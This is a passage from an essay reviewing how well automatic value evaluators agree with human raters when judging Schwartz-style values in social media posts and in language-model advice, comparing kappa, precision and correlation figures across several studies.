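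To adjust the predictions to individuals, Epstein and colleagues asked every rater 25 extra questions, each about one value in one post. They chose the questions by finding the main patterns in how 51 people had disagreed in an earlier test. For each value, a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) then predicted a person's rating from the tuned model's ratings and that person's 25 answers. This raised the correlation by 0.040, whereas tuning on consensus had raised it by 0.129, so most of the improvement came from learning what raters have in common.

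### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Epstein and colleagues call their measure extremely conservative, because it understates how far people agree. Most ratings are 0, so small differences change many ranks. Suppose one rater gives a post 5 for caring and 0 for everything else. If a second rater differs only in giving tolerance a 1, their correlation is 0.73 instead of 1. If one rater gives a 1 only to caring and another gives a 1 only to dependability, the correlation is slightly negative, even though they agree on 17 of the 19 values and the other two are neighbours on the Schwartz circle. When both raters give 0 to everything, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the pair is left out of the average.

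In other cases the measure is lenient. The correlation is also undefined when one rater sees no values and the other sees several, so some clear disagreements are excluded. If one rater gives caring a 1 and another gives it a 6, their ratings correlate perfectly as long as neither sees any other value.

The mean absolute error, the average gap in points, does reflect strength. On average, a single person's rating differed from the mean of the post's other raters by 1.11 points, while the tuned model's differed from the consensus by 0.76. People differed most on caring and humility (1.62 points each) and least on personal security (0.41).

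The figure for personal security is low because nearly everyone gave it 0, so it doesn't show that people are good at recognising this value. Its average rating was 0.63 on posts that a preliminary classifier had flagged for it and 0.21 on the rest. A program that always returned 0 would probably have come closer to the consensus than the tuned model, whose error on this value was 0.40.

Even a perfect evaluator would correlate with individual raters at well below 1. Suppose each rating combines a reading that all raters share with a random error that is independent for each rater. If two raters correlate at r, each correlates with the shared reading at √r. For r = 0.201, that is about 0.45, which is a fairer upper limit than 1 for judging the tuned model's 0.294. This limit is rough, because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations and assumes that all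 disagreement is random.

Some of the disagreement was related to people's own values. For 8 of the 19 values, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. These were dominance, resources, achievement, stimulation, both kinds of self-direction and both kinds of security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. Some people may also give high ratings whether they are describing themselves or a post, but that habit should have affected more than eight values.

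Raters' comments show how two readings of the same text can both make sense. One post described a football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher after a professional team picked him. One rater wrote that it is important to thank those who inspire us, which suggests caring and dependability. Another wrote that the post was about his success, which suggests achievement.

### One value out of ten

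People agreed far more often when Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked them to choose a single value. For each of 1,000 short Russian texts, two of twelve annotators picked the most prominent of the ten original Schwartz values, using a guide with definitions and examples. The two chose the same value for 62.4% of texts, compared with about 10% expected by chance, and kappa was 0.58.

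However, the texts were unusually clear. Chetvergov and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and ValueLlama, the trained evaluator from Ye and colleagues' pipeline, label 43,165 candidate texts. The models agreed on about a third of them, and the researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring of these for each value. They used the label both models had chosen as the reference.

Both annotators chose the reference label for 611 texts, exactly one did for 339, and neither did for 50. When the two annotators agreed with each other, they almost always agreed with the reference too (611 of 624 texts). In most disagreements, one annotator chose the reference label and the other chose something else. Some of those pairs might have agreed if they could have marked two values.

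Chetvergov and colleagues then gave the texts to 21 models, with the names of the ten values but no definitions, and asked each for its first, second and third choice. One model often failed to give a usable answer, so they left it out of the main analysis. The other 20 put the reference value first 68.3% of the time and among their three choices 89.2% of the time. In 50.9% of their errors, the models chose a value next to the reference value on the circle, compared with 24.4% if each model's wrong labels were shuffled at random.

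Eight confusions recurred across models. The table shows four of them, counting a two-way confusion once.

| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

The models also tended to label security as power, and achievement as self-direction. In the texts that at least half of them mislabelled, they typically treated fairness to everyone as kindness to particular people, inherited custom as obedience, and protection as domination. Stimulation and hedonism seem hard to tell apart, with each mistaken for the other, but most of the other confusions ran mainly one way.

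All eight remained when Chetvergov and colleagues looked only at the 611 texts where both people had confirmed the reference, so unclear texts don't explain them. The models found tradition in only 60.5% of the texts that carried it, and universalism in only 47.5%. A developer who used one of these models to check for tradition would therefore undercount it, and some of the missed texts would be reported as conformity.

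The size of these errors varies greatly between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best model, Gemma-4-26B, chose the reference value for 85.9% of all texts. The models might have done better with definitions in the prompt, which the annotators had and they didn't.

### Why agreement varies so much

Agreement can also be barely better than chance. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five people to label 50 comments in which residents of a Dutch municipality explained their choices on energy policy. The annotators could pick several values from a list of 54, which the researchers then merged into 20. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.01. The same people reached 0.51 when they labelled the comments' topics, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low agreement on values.

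| Study | Texts | Task | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Posts from real feeds | Rate 19 values from 0 to 6 | Spearman 0.20 |
| Dobrinoiu and colleagues | Comments on energy policy | Pick any of 54 values | Kappa 0.01 |
| Chetvergov and colleagues | Texts on which two models agreed | Pick one of 10 values | Kappa 0.58 |

These statistics measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly, but the studies' designs explain much of the difference between them. Chetvergov and colleagues removed most unclear texts before annotation, and their annotators had to agree only on the strongest value. For example, raters might all choose self-direction as the main value of the bakery reply, but disagree about caring, tradition, stimulation and humility if they had to rate 19 values.

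Training helps, though its effect is hard to isolate. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compares how well people agreed when labelling three collections of texts for the five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty. It measures agreement as twice the raw agreement minus one. Trained annotators scored between 0.52 and 0.83 on tweets and Reddit comments, while crowd workers scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on news. But the texts also differed, and the raters in Epstein and colleagues' study disagreed despite practice and a test.

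Clearer instructions can increase agreement between people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks from political science with three human coders and 13 models. For one task with low agreement, on the domestic politics of a country's adversary, they rewrote the instructions with sharper definitions and explicit exclusions. Agreement among the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on the same 100 texts. The coders were the researchers, who had written the new instructions and already seen the texts, so the gain for other people would probably be smaller.

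Rare labels lower these statistics, as very common ones do. The three coders gave the same answer 90% of the time on whether texts raised commercial issues, but alpha was only 0.37.

### Disagreement as error

These results could mean that each text has a correct label, which people sometimes miss because they are inattentive or misunderstand the instructions. If so, adding raters would bring the average closer to the correct label.

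Skorski and Landowska used a refined version of this idea, the Dawid-Skene model. It assumes that each text has one true label and that each rater makes mistakes at a steady rate, then estimates both from all the labels together. For a given text,

P(true label is k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ P(rater j's answer, if the true label is k)

where πₖ is how common label k is overall and the product runs over the text's raters. Suppose tradition is present in half of all texts. One rater, who is right 90% of the time, says that it is present, and two raters who are right 60% of the time say that it is absent. "Present" gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 and "absent" gets 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability of "present" is therefore 80%, although most of the raters said "absent".

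Skorski and Landowska applied this method to more than 250,000 labels and treated each language model as one more rater. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of raters. Measured against the estimated true labels, people missed 52.7% of the moral content on average and the models missed 19.4%, but the models raised more false alarms (16.1%, against 10.1% for people).

In one example, a writer asks whether the French president should dispose of Algeria's dictator. No human annotator found moral language in the post, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority. Skorski and Landowska count this as a human error. They selected cases for an independent expert to check, and the expert agreed with the models in most of them. However, the expert and the models may just have a lower threshold for calling something moral. The Dawid-Skene model can't distinguish between these explanations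 because it assumes there is one true label. It therefore gives a high error rate to any group of raters who consistently read texts differently from the rest.

### Disagreement as perception

The other view, called perspectivism, is that people can see different values in a text without anyone being wrong. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator linked this argument to universalism, because such a system gives everyone a chance. Another linked it to achievement and personal security, because such a system solves problems better. A majority vote would leave out at least one of these interpretations.

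Epstein and colleagues defend this view by pointing out that their raters disagreed even after training, and that some of the disagreement was predictable from the raters' own values and answers. This predictability rules out pure carelessness, but it doesn't show that every reading is legitimate, since someone who always confuses humility with politeness would be predictable too. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes different plausible readings from errors such as misread guidelines. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. As *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) points out, people disagree even about medical diagnoses and parts of speech, where a single right answer seems more likely.

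Nakamura and colleagues also suggest that coders disagree because the text or the instructions are ambiguous. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, models matched a coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% when they didn't. Models would struggle with the same texts as coders if those texts were ambiguous or appealed to different people for different reasons, but not if the coders' disagreements came from random lapses.

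If perceptions legitimately differ, an evaluator could predict the labels of each person or group separately. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group labels by the values behind them and train a model to give accurate probabilities within each group. Predicting individuals' labels is harder. Dobrinoiu and colleagues showed a model how each annotator had labelled sentiment, emotion, argument and topic in ten comments. This raised its average F1 for that person's value labels from 0.22 to 0.35, which is still low. Homayounirad and colleagues tried to identify arguments that would divide annotators by predicting each annotator's labels, but this method did worse than chance. A model trained to flag such arguments directly reached an F1 of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing.

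Methods that predict each annotator's judgements may also work poorly for the people they are supposed to help. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* that these methods generally work better for annotators who tend to agree with others.

### Whether a text has one correct score

Suppose six people rate how strongly the bakery reply expresses tradition. Three give it 6 because it praises the family's tradition, and three give it 0 because it recommends breaking with it. A judge that returns 3 matches the average exactly but is three points away from every rater. If the split is due to error, more raters should eventually show which answer is right. If it is due to differences in how people perceive the reply, more raters will only confirm the split, and the two groups' scores are more informative than the average.

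For an induced value, the developer can settle some disagreements between raters by definition. If the instructions say that praise doesn't count unless the advice follows it, the raters who gave 6 are mistaken. This is good enough for testing whether a model followed the developer's definition, but it doesn't support a claim that users will find the assistant respectful of tradition, because users haven't read the instructions.

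One shared set of labels can still be good enough for some purposes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labelled posts for Schwartz values, and a program reordered people's feeds by the values they had chosen. The labels were the same for every user, yet users could generally recognise the feeds they had designed. A few labels that a user would dispute matter less in a feed of many posts than in a single answer.

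When some answers have no agreed label, researchers can report a frequency as a range. Nakamura and colleagues calculate the lower end by counting every ambiguous text as lacking the label and the upper end by counting every one as having it. People identify the ambiguous texts in a random sample, and disagreement among several models serves as a guide for the rest. If 90 of an assistant's 200 answers clearly express tradition and another 30 are ambiguous, the frequency is between 45% and 60%. If it was between 20% and 30% before the induction, it rose by at least 15 percentage points however the ambiguous answers are counted. If it was between 40% and 50%, the ranges overlap, and researchers can't tell from the labels whether it rose.

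## How well have scores of induced values matched human judgement?

Four of the studies described so far compared their automatic value labels with people's, and the results range from a correlation of 0.48 to an acceptance rate of 98.8%. Much of that range comes from the teams asking people to check different things.

### Fifteen values and one extractor

Arora and colleagues induced 15 values in eight open models from three families, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral NeMo. Some were base models, trained only to continue text, and the rest had some training as assistants. One small model, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, extracted values at every stage, using the same open-ended prompt as Huang and colleagues. The researchers used its labels to select examples for each training set and later to check whether the induced models' outputs expressed the target value, so an error in the extractor could affect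 both training and evaluation.

The human check used 100 responses from each training set, in all of which the extractor had already found the target value. For each response, three raters ticked the values they saw from a list of the target and three distractors. Precision averaged 76.7% when a tick from any one rater was enough to confirm the target.

The table gives the precision for each value and the overlap between raters' ticks (the number of values both of two raters ticked, divided by the number either ticked). The last column gives the share of outputs in which the extractor found the value when training and prompting were combined, averaged over the eight models.

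| Value | Precision (%) | Overlap between raters | Found in outputs after induction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 99 | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| Deception | 97 | 0.54 | 9.4 |
| Legality | 94 | 0.55 | 20.4 |
| Honesty | 84 | 0.46 | 24.6 |
| Engagement | 83 | 0.48 | 2.2 |
| Personalization | 82 | 0.45 | 8.5 |
| Humor | 80 | 0.48 | 13.5 |
| Justice | 79 | 0.47 | 50.4 |
| Open-mindedness | 78 | 0.45 | 16.6 |
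| Privacy | 77 | 0.43 | 15.1 |
| Creativity | 73 | 0.52 | 21.9 |
| Fairness | 69 | 0.47 | 46.9 |
| Discretion | 63 | 0.37 | 4.6 |
| Curiosity | 54 | 0.52 | 14.1 |
| Empathy | 38 | 0.53 | 70.6 |

Raters confirmed empathy in only 38% of the responses that the extractor labelled with it. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because most assistants express empathy by default, so people don't notice it as a value. The overlap between raters fits this explanation. It was at least as high on the empathy examples (0.53) as on the honesty examples (0.46), so raters were probably applying a shared standard that the extractor didn't follow. Raters also often confused curiosity with engagement, since follow-up questions can be a sign of either. Without empathy and curiosity, the average precision is 81.4%.

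Accepting a single tick merges the raters' answers by union, which is the most generous rule. Three raters who each ticked one of the four boxes at random would confirm the target 58% of the time. The real chance level depends on how often raters ticked the distractors, which Arora and colleagues don't report. The random baselines they give, 5.9% and 29.3%, are for programs that pick one or five labels from a list of 16, so they don't apply to people choosing among four.

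A stricter count requires all three raters to tick the same value. Arora and colleagues left out the 46% of examples where the raters had no ticked value in common. In the remaining 54%, the target was among the shared values 77.2% of the time. That rate is similar to the first result, but across the full set, all three raters confirmed the target in about 42% of examples (0.54 × 0.77). A majority vote would give a figure between 42% and 77%.

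Two larger models repeated the check on every training example. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed the target in 81.0% of them and Mistral Small 24B in 71.7%. Both listed about five values per response, so they had more chances to include the target than a rater who ticked one or two.

### From training examples to outputs

The induced models then wrote essays, raps and other texts on political issues, and the extractor labelled those too. For the instruct version of OLMo 2, the average frequency of the target value changed as follows:

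| Induction | Target value found |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Training only | 3.9% |
| Prompting only | 53.8% |
| Both | 56.4% |

Base models behaved differently. The Llama base model went from 1.4% to 8.8% with training, ignored the prompt (1.2%), and reached 27.4% with both.

Arora and colleagues report no human ratings of these outputs. The precision they measured may not apply to them, because the training examples were answers to ordinary chatbot requests and precision depends on how common a value is. If the extractor wrongly found the target value in 2% of the texts that lack it, about 2 of the 2.7 points for the untouched OLMo model would be errors, and precision would be roughly 27%. The same error rate would account for only about one of the 53.8 points for the prompted model.

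An error of this kind therefore can't explain the 51-point jump from prompting, but it could easily explain the 1.2 points from training if training changed the texts in a way that slightly raised the error rate. The jump would be in doubt only if prompting itself caused many false labels, for instance because a prompted model names the value in its text.

The extractor found empathy, its least precise label, in the most outputs (70.6%), and violence, its most precise, in very few. If the 38% precision for empathy also held for these outputs, a rater would confirm it in only about 27% of all outputs, plus any where the extractor missed it. Across all 15 values, the Spearman correlation between precision and frequency is about -0.4. With so few values this could be chance, but here the values that seem to have been induced most successfully tend to have the least support from the human check.

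Inducing creativity made the extractor report innovation as well, and inducing justice made it report fairness. Arora and colleagues interpret this as related values appearing together, but an extractor with two names for one behaviour would produce the same pattern, and no person checked these extra labels either.

Arora and colleagues used GPT-o4-mini to measure one side effect, human-like language. It judged whether the induced models claimed feelings, bodies or relationships, and whether they validated the user. For evidence that such judgements are reliable, the researchers relied on another group's earlier comparison, in which 37 people annotated 924 dialogue turns and model judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. This is reasonable support for using a judge on that task, although those turns came from other models.

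### Advice fitted to a user's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked people to rate outputs from only some of their methods. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote advice on 132 scenarios for each of 152 real value profiles, giving 20,064 responses per personalised method. GPT-4o-mini then rated the values in each response, and a program calculated the Spearman correlation between those ratings and the user's profile.

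| Method | Correlation with profile | Did people rate its values? |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | Yes |
| User's age, gender, politics and ethnicity in the prompt | 0.133 | No |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | No |
| Targeted prompt (two relevant values) | 0.372 | Yes |
| Activation steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | No |
| Fine-tuning and targeted prompt | 0.522 | No |

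By this measure, the targeted prompt nearly tripled the match with users' profiles. It also raised the correlation from 0.096 to 0.541 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.064 to 0.354 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but people did not rate those responses.

In the human study, 51 participants each read ten responses, five without personalization and five with the targeted prompt. For each response, they rated six values from 1 to 6, three relevant to the scenario and three irrelevant. This produced 3,060 ratings over 95 scenarios.

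| Values rated | No personalization | Targeted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Target values | 4.44 | 4.62 |
| Other relevant values | 3.99 | 4.00 |
| Irrelevant values | 3.23 | 3.24 |

The target values rose by 0.19 points before rounding (p = .031) and the others hardly changed. That is the right pattern, because a prompt that only made the responses more emphatic would probably have raised all three rows. The evidence is not strong, since a strict correction for three comparisons would require p to be below .017, but some researchers wouldn't apply the correction because the target values were the obvious ones to test.

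The rise of 0.19 points and the near tripling of the correlation can both be right, because small changes in the strength of values can greatly improve their order. Suppose tradition matters most to the baker's daughter and self-direction comes second. If a judge rates one reply 4 for tradition and 5 for self-direction, the order is wrong and the correlation over those two values is -1. If the judge rates another reply 5 and 4, the correlation is 1, although each rating differs by only one point. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did not calculate profile correlations from the human ratings, so it is unknown whether people would also find that the order had improved so much.

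Participants rated the target values 0.45 points above the other relevant values even in the unpersonalised responses, where nothing had steered the model towards them. The study matched scenarios to each participant's questionnaire, so the target values were ones the participant cared about. People who hold a value sometimes see more of it in a text, as Epstein and colleagues found with social media posts. The target values may also have been more central to the scenarios. Either effect should raise the ratings for both personalised and unpersonalised responses, so it should not change the difference between them much.

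### What a correlation of 0.48 covers

Across all 3,060 pairs of ratings, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.48. The correlation was 0.44 for the unpersonalised responses and 0.51 for those with the targeted prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh call this agreement substantial, given that people agree only moderately about values.

Half of the ratings were for irrelevant values, which makes a moderate correlation easier to reach. People rated relevant values about a point higher than irrelevant ones. If their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points (a guess, since the paper doesn't give one), a program that gave every relevant value a 5 and every irrelevant value a 2 would correlate with them at about 0.3 without reading the response. The profile correlation uses only relevant values, so the judge has to tell those apart. The judge's agreement with people on that harder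 task is probably below 0.48.

Differences in the wording of the questions, by contrast, may have lowered the agreement between participants and the judge. Participants rated how much emphasis a response placed on a value, while the judge rated how far the response reflected it and considered only the recommendation and its reasoning. A person could reasonably say that the bakery reply places some emphasis on tradition because it praises the family's tradition, while the judge should give it a 1 or 2.

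Poole and Jahanbakhsh report agreement for each kind of response but not for each value, which makes another of their results hard to interpret. With fine-tuning and the targeted prompt, the profile correlation was 0.61 for users who put preserving nature first and 0.41 for those who put dominance first. They suggest that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults make self-enhancing values harder to induce. This is plausible, but the judge may also be worse at recognising dominance in advice.

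### The fine-tuned responses

Participants did not rate the values in the fine-tuned responses, which had the highest automatic scores. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose the targeted prompt instead, for two reasons. Fine-tuning also changes a model's style, and they did not want style to affect the participants' or the judge's ratings. They also argue that the targeted prompt steers more weakly than the combined methods, so agreement on the combined methods' responses should be at least as high.

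The second argument has some support, because agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.51 when the prompt made the target values stronger. But it depends on the judge scoring fine-tuned text as people do. If something in the new style affects the judge's scores, agreement could be lower for the fine-tuned responses even though they express the values more strongly.

A parallel study of reasoning gives grounds for that worry. A second judge, GPT-4o, scored from 1 to 5 how well each response's reasons supported its recommendation. Using the same instructions, 52 people scored a sample of 299 responses, which this time included responses from fine-tuned models.

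| Responses | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 4.10 | 3.97 | 0.13 |
| Targeted prompt | 4.04 | 3.88 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuning and targeted prompt | 3.88 | 3.41 | 0.47 |

People and the judge ranked the three methods in the same order, but fine-tuning lowered the judge's ratings about two and a half times as much as people's. Compared with no personalization, the drop was 0.56 points in the judge's ratings and 0.22 in people's. A developer who used only the judge would therefore overestimate how much people think fine-tuning damages reasoning.

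Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge penalised the values themselves, although its instructions told it not to. Even with only the targeted prompt, it gave lower scores to advice based on personal values such as achievement (3.68) than to advice based on social ones such as caring (3.86). A reaction to the fine-tuned style would also be consistent with the table. In either case, the judge agreed closely with people on two kinds of response but noticeably less on the third. The value judge is a different model with a different task, so it may not have the same fault, but nobody has tested it on those responses. Fine-tuning's lead over the targeted prompt, 0.522 to 0.372, depends on the value judge alone.

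The individual scores also matched human judgement less well than the averages suggest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. It was 0.21 between the judge and a person and 0.10 between two people. Both figures are low, although the judge did agree with people about twice as well as people agreed with each other, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out. Most ratings were probably close to 4, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance.

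### Do model labels beat a single annotator?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh also defend their value judge with earlier research. They state that model labels agree with the human consensus more than individual annotators do, citing two 2026 publications on reordering social media feeds: *Alexandria*, by Kolluri, Su and colleagues, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues. They conclude that a model is the more reliable way to find values in text.

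The claim may compare a model's agreement with the consensus to one person's agreement with the same consensus, which would be a fair test. Or it may compare the model's agreement with the consensus to the agreement between two individuals, which favours the model even if it is no more accurate than they are.

The claim also doesn't hold for every model. In the social media study by Epstein and colleagues, GPT-4o matched individuals less well than another person did until the researchers tuned it on human ratings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to judge values, and they prompted it with definitions and examples but did not tune it. Their value study can't show whether it matches individuals as well as another person does, because they don't report how much participants agreed with each other.

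Even if a model judge won a fair comparison on social media posts, that would be only indirect evidence of how well it judges advice. A post usually makes one point, whereas a chatbot's advice often mentions several values and favours one of them, so a judge can make mistakes on advice that posts would rarely reveal. The earlier research is a good reason to try a model as a judge, but researchers still need to measure the model's agreement with people on the responses they want to score.

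### ValueJudge and rewritten advice

Rakshit and colleagues compared ValueJudge, their two-stage evaluator, with human labels on 240 examples and found a kappa of about 0.62. Two people who used the same labelling procedure reached a kappa of 0.75 on whether each value was present, and 0.81 when they also had to give its stance.

The kappas of 0.62 and 0.81 imply that the judge disagreed with people about twice as often as people disagreed with each other, provided that agreement expected by chance (pₑ) was about the same in both comparisons and that the 0.62 covers stance as well as presence. The rate of disagreement is (1 - κ)(1 - pₑ), so the two rates are in the ratio 0.38 to 0.19. The judge's kappa would be too favourable if any of the 240 examples were used to revise its definitions.

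Those figures measure how well ValueJudge labels a text. Rakshit and colleagues also tested whether people notice the changes in values that it reports. They recorded which values a model said it would encourage in a scenario. A group of cooperating models then revised the advice, the reasoning before it, or both, to bring them closer to those values. This is a form of induction, with the stated values as the target profile.

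For each of 60 scenarios, people saw the target profile and two unlabelled pieces of advice, one original and one revised, and chose the one that better matched the profile. The table shows their choices alongside the automatic score, which is the macro-F1 between the target profile and the values ValueJudge detected in the advice.

| What the models revised | Rounds | Score before | Score after | Revised advice preferred, without ties |
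|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 1 | 0.451 | 0.539 | 68.0% |
| Advice | 2 | 0.451 | 0.577 | 65.2% |
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.432 | 0.431 | 56.7% |
| Reasoning | 2 | 0.432 | 0.444 | 60.0% |
| Both | 1 | 0.432 | 0.533 | 72.4% |
| Both | 2 | 0.432 | 0.521 | 71.4% |

People's preferences and ValueJudge's scores agree on the main result. Revising the advice helped considerably, whether or not the models also revised the reasoning, while revising only the reasoning helped little or not at all. People's preferences are useful evidence here because the revision process used ValueJudge to find faults and approve drafts, so some of the rise in its scores was built in, even if people did not prefer the revisions.

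The human test supports ValueJudge on gains of around 0.1 in the score, but it is too small to check gains of 0.01 or 0.04. A second round of revising the advice raised the automatic score from 0.539 to 0.577, but people's preference for the revised version fell slightly. This fall could easily be chance, because with 60 comparisons, even before removing ties, the 95% interval around a 68% preference runs from about 56% to 80%. The 56.7% preference for advice from revised reasoning could also easily be chance.

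People judged which advice better fitted a whole profile of ten values, so they could prefer a revision that fixed only one prominent value. Their choices don't show whether ValueJudge's score for a single value, such as tradition, was right for any particular response.

### An acceptance rate of 98.8%

Huang and colleagues report the highest of the four figures. Human reviewers found that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. In 94% of the cases they checked, reviewers also agreed with the filter that selected conversations calling for judgement.

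Arora and colleagues later gave the same extraction prompt to Mistral-Instruct-v0.3. The difference between 98.8% and 76.7% may be partly due to the model, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much more capable. But the two checks also gave people different tasks. Reviewers who see a label such as "clarity" next to a competent answer have to find a reason to reject it, whereas raters with four unmarked boxes have to notice the value themselves and decide that it is worth ticking.

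Default values make this difference larger. The most frequent labels in Huang and colleagues' study, such as helpfulness and clarity, are hard to dispute for most of an assistant's answers. Raters in the other study left most of the empathy labels unconfirmed. If they had been shown the word "empathy" first and then asked whether it was wrong, they might well have accepted it far more often.

An acceptance rate also covers only the values that the extractor listed, so an extractor that wrote "helpfulness" for every conversation might score very well. Claude's labels were much more varied than that, so its high rate is still informative and shows that reviewers rarely found a label unreasonable.

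The evidence for induced values is indirect. Huang and colleagues studied an assistant in everyday use and didn't induce a chosen value to compare results before and after. A developer can conclude from the 98.8% figure that a capable model seldom reports values that people can't see in a conversation, but the figure doesn't show whether that model would detect when an instruction to express the value of tradition had failed.

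### Why the figures cannot be ranked

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Values that the extractor had listed | 98.8% accepted |
| Arora and colleagues | Training examples with the target among four options | 76.7% precision with one tick from three raters |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Presence and stance of ten values | Kappa of about 0.62 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Strength of six values in each response | Correlation of 0.48 |

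This table can't be used to rank the evaluators, because each row uses a different statistic and the studies don't provide the information needed to convert one into another.

The precision implied by a given kappa depends on how often the judge and the rater find the value. If each finds it in 30% of texts and their kappa is 0.62, chance agreement is 0.58 and raw agreement is 0.84. They disagree on the other 16% of texts, and only the judge found the value in half of those, so its precision is 73%. If each finds the value in 60% of texts, the same kappa gives a precision of 85%. The judge would rank below the Mistral extractor (76.7%) in the first case and above it in the second. Kappa can't be calculated from precision for the top two rows, because it also requires labels for texts in which the evaluator found nothing.

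The rules for combining raters' judgements matter as much as the evaluator. The Mistral extractor's precision was 77% when a label needed approval from only one rater, but all three raters approved only about 42% of its labels. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them is larger than the gap between the first two rows of the table.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Deciding whether a reply contains violence is easier than rating how much it emphasises humility, so people would disagree more about the second regardless of the evaluator being checked. Rakshit and colleagues provide a human benchmark on the same kind of label, which makes their 0.62 easier to interpret than the 0.48 for advice. A correlation of 0.48 could be close to the best possible if two participants' ratings would correlate at 0.5, or poor if they would correlate at 0.8.

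All four evaluators are also built on models from 2024 or early 2025, so a newer model with the same prompt might do better. To find out which evaluator matches people best, researchers would have to run all four on the same outputs, from both induced and untouched models, and compare the results with the same raters' labels.

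## Does the score track the value or its surface signs?

An evaluator can agree with people on everyday answers by relying on signs that usually accompany a value, such as its name, a warm tone or a follow-up question. This shortcut can fail when someone induces the value in a model, because doing so may add the signs without changing the advice. Even an evaluator unrelated to the model it scores can make this mistake.

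### Counting the name

An evaluator that gives credit for naming a value will count it as a success if the assistant says "As someone who values tradition" and then recommends the ship, as it would have done anyway.

The risk is greatest with prompts that ask for explicit expression, as Arora and colleagues' prompt did. In models already trained as assistants, this prompt reduced the number of different values the extractor found in the outputs, whereas fine-tuning alone increased it. The drop could come from texts that kept repeating one value word or from texts that really concentrated on one value.

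For each value, Han and colleagues extracted one steering direction from responses written under an instruction to prioritise the value, and another from responses written without that instruction. The two directions partly overlapped, and both could induce the value. But the part found only in the first direction also made models follow instructions more closely, even in translation and in jailbreaking (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). A score obtained with a value prompt may therefore partly measure how well the model follows instructions.

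Better instructions for the judge can reduce the error. In one worked example in the ValueJudge prompt, the text mentions a worry about safety but advises being honest with one's family, and the correct answer includes benevolence but not security. However, the same prompt also includes a tip to look for mentions of "history", "culture" or "modesty" as signs of tradition. A judge following this tip might find tradition in a reply that brings up the bakery's history only to dismiss it.

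Some evidence suggests that ValueJudge responds to more than the names of values. Rakshit and colleagues had models revise advice to fit a value profile and told them not to name any value, and the score still rose. If the models obeyed, value names can't explain the rise, although stock phrases associated with a value still could.

### Default values and close neighbours

An evaluator could judge every answer empathetic because the assistant always begins with "I'm sorry, that sounds difficult". Another evaluator might treat the phrase as ordinary politeness and miss an answer that shows unusual care.

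The extractor in Arora and colleagues seems to make the first error, since raters confirmed only 38% of its empathy labels in the training data. Arora and colleagues also induced 14 other values in models, including violence. Empathy was among the five most common labels for 8 of these values in models with some assistant training, and for 12 in base models. If the extractor overcounts empathy, much of this apparent spillover may be labelling error.

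Another odd result was that, after deception was induced in the assistant-trained models, the most common labels were transparency, accountability, understanding, respect and justice. Arora and colleagues conclude that the models' safety training took precedence over the induction. That is plausible, but a deceptive essay may also use the language of openness and accountability, and an extractor that relies on wording would label it with those values. Someone who knew the facts would have to read the essays to tell which explanation is right.

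Similar values can share the same signs. If the assistant asks the baker's daughter, "What draws you to the ship?", the question could show curiosity about her or an attempt to keep her talking. As an earlier section described, raters often confused curiosity with engagement, and their guidelines may have contributed. Under the guidelines, follow-up questions could count as engagement, curiosity or personalization, depending on context. But in the only example of a written justification, follow-up questions were a reason for ticking engagement. Raters who followed that example would sometimes have left curiosity unticked, so the 54% precision for curiosity may partly reflect the guidelines.

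### Length, detail and warmth

Longer answers give an evaluator more chances to wrongly detect a value. Suppose it wrongly detects tradition in 10% of paragraphs, independently. It will then do so in 10% of one-paragraph answers but 41% of five-paragraph answers (1 - 0.9⁵). An induction that only makes answers longer would therefore raise the tradition score and seem to work.

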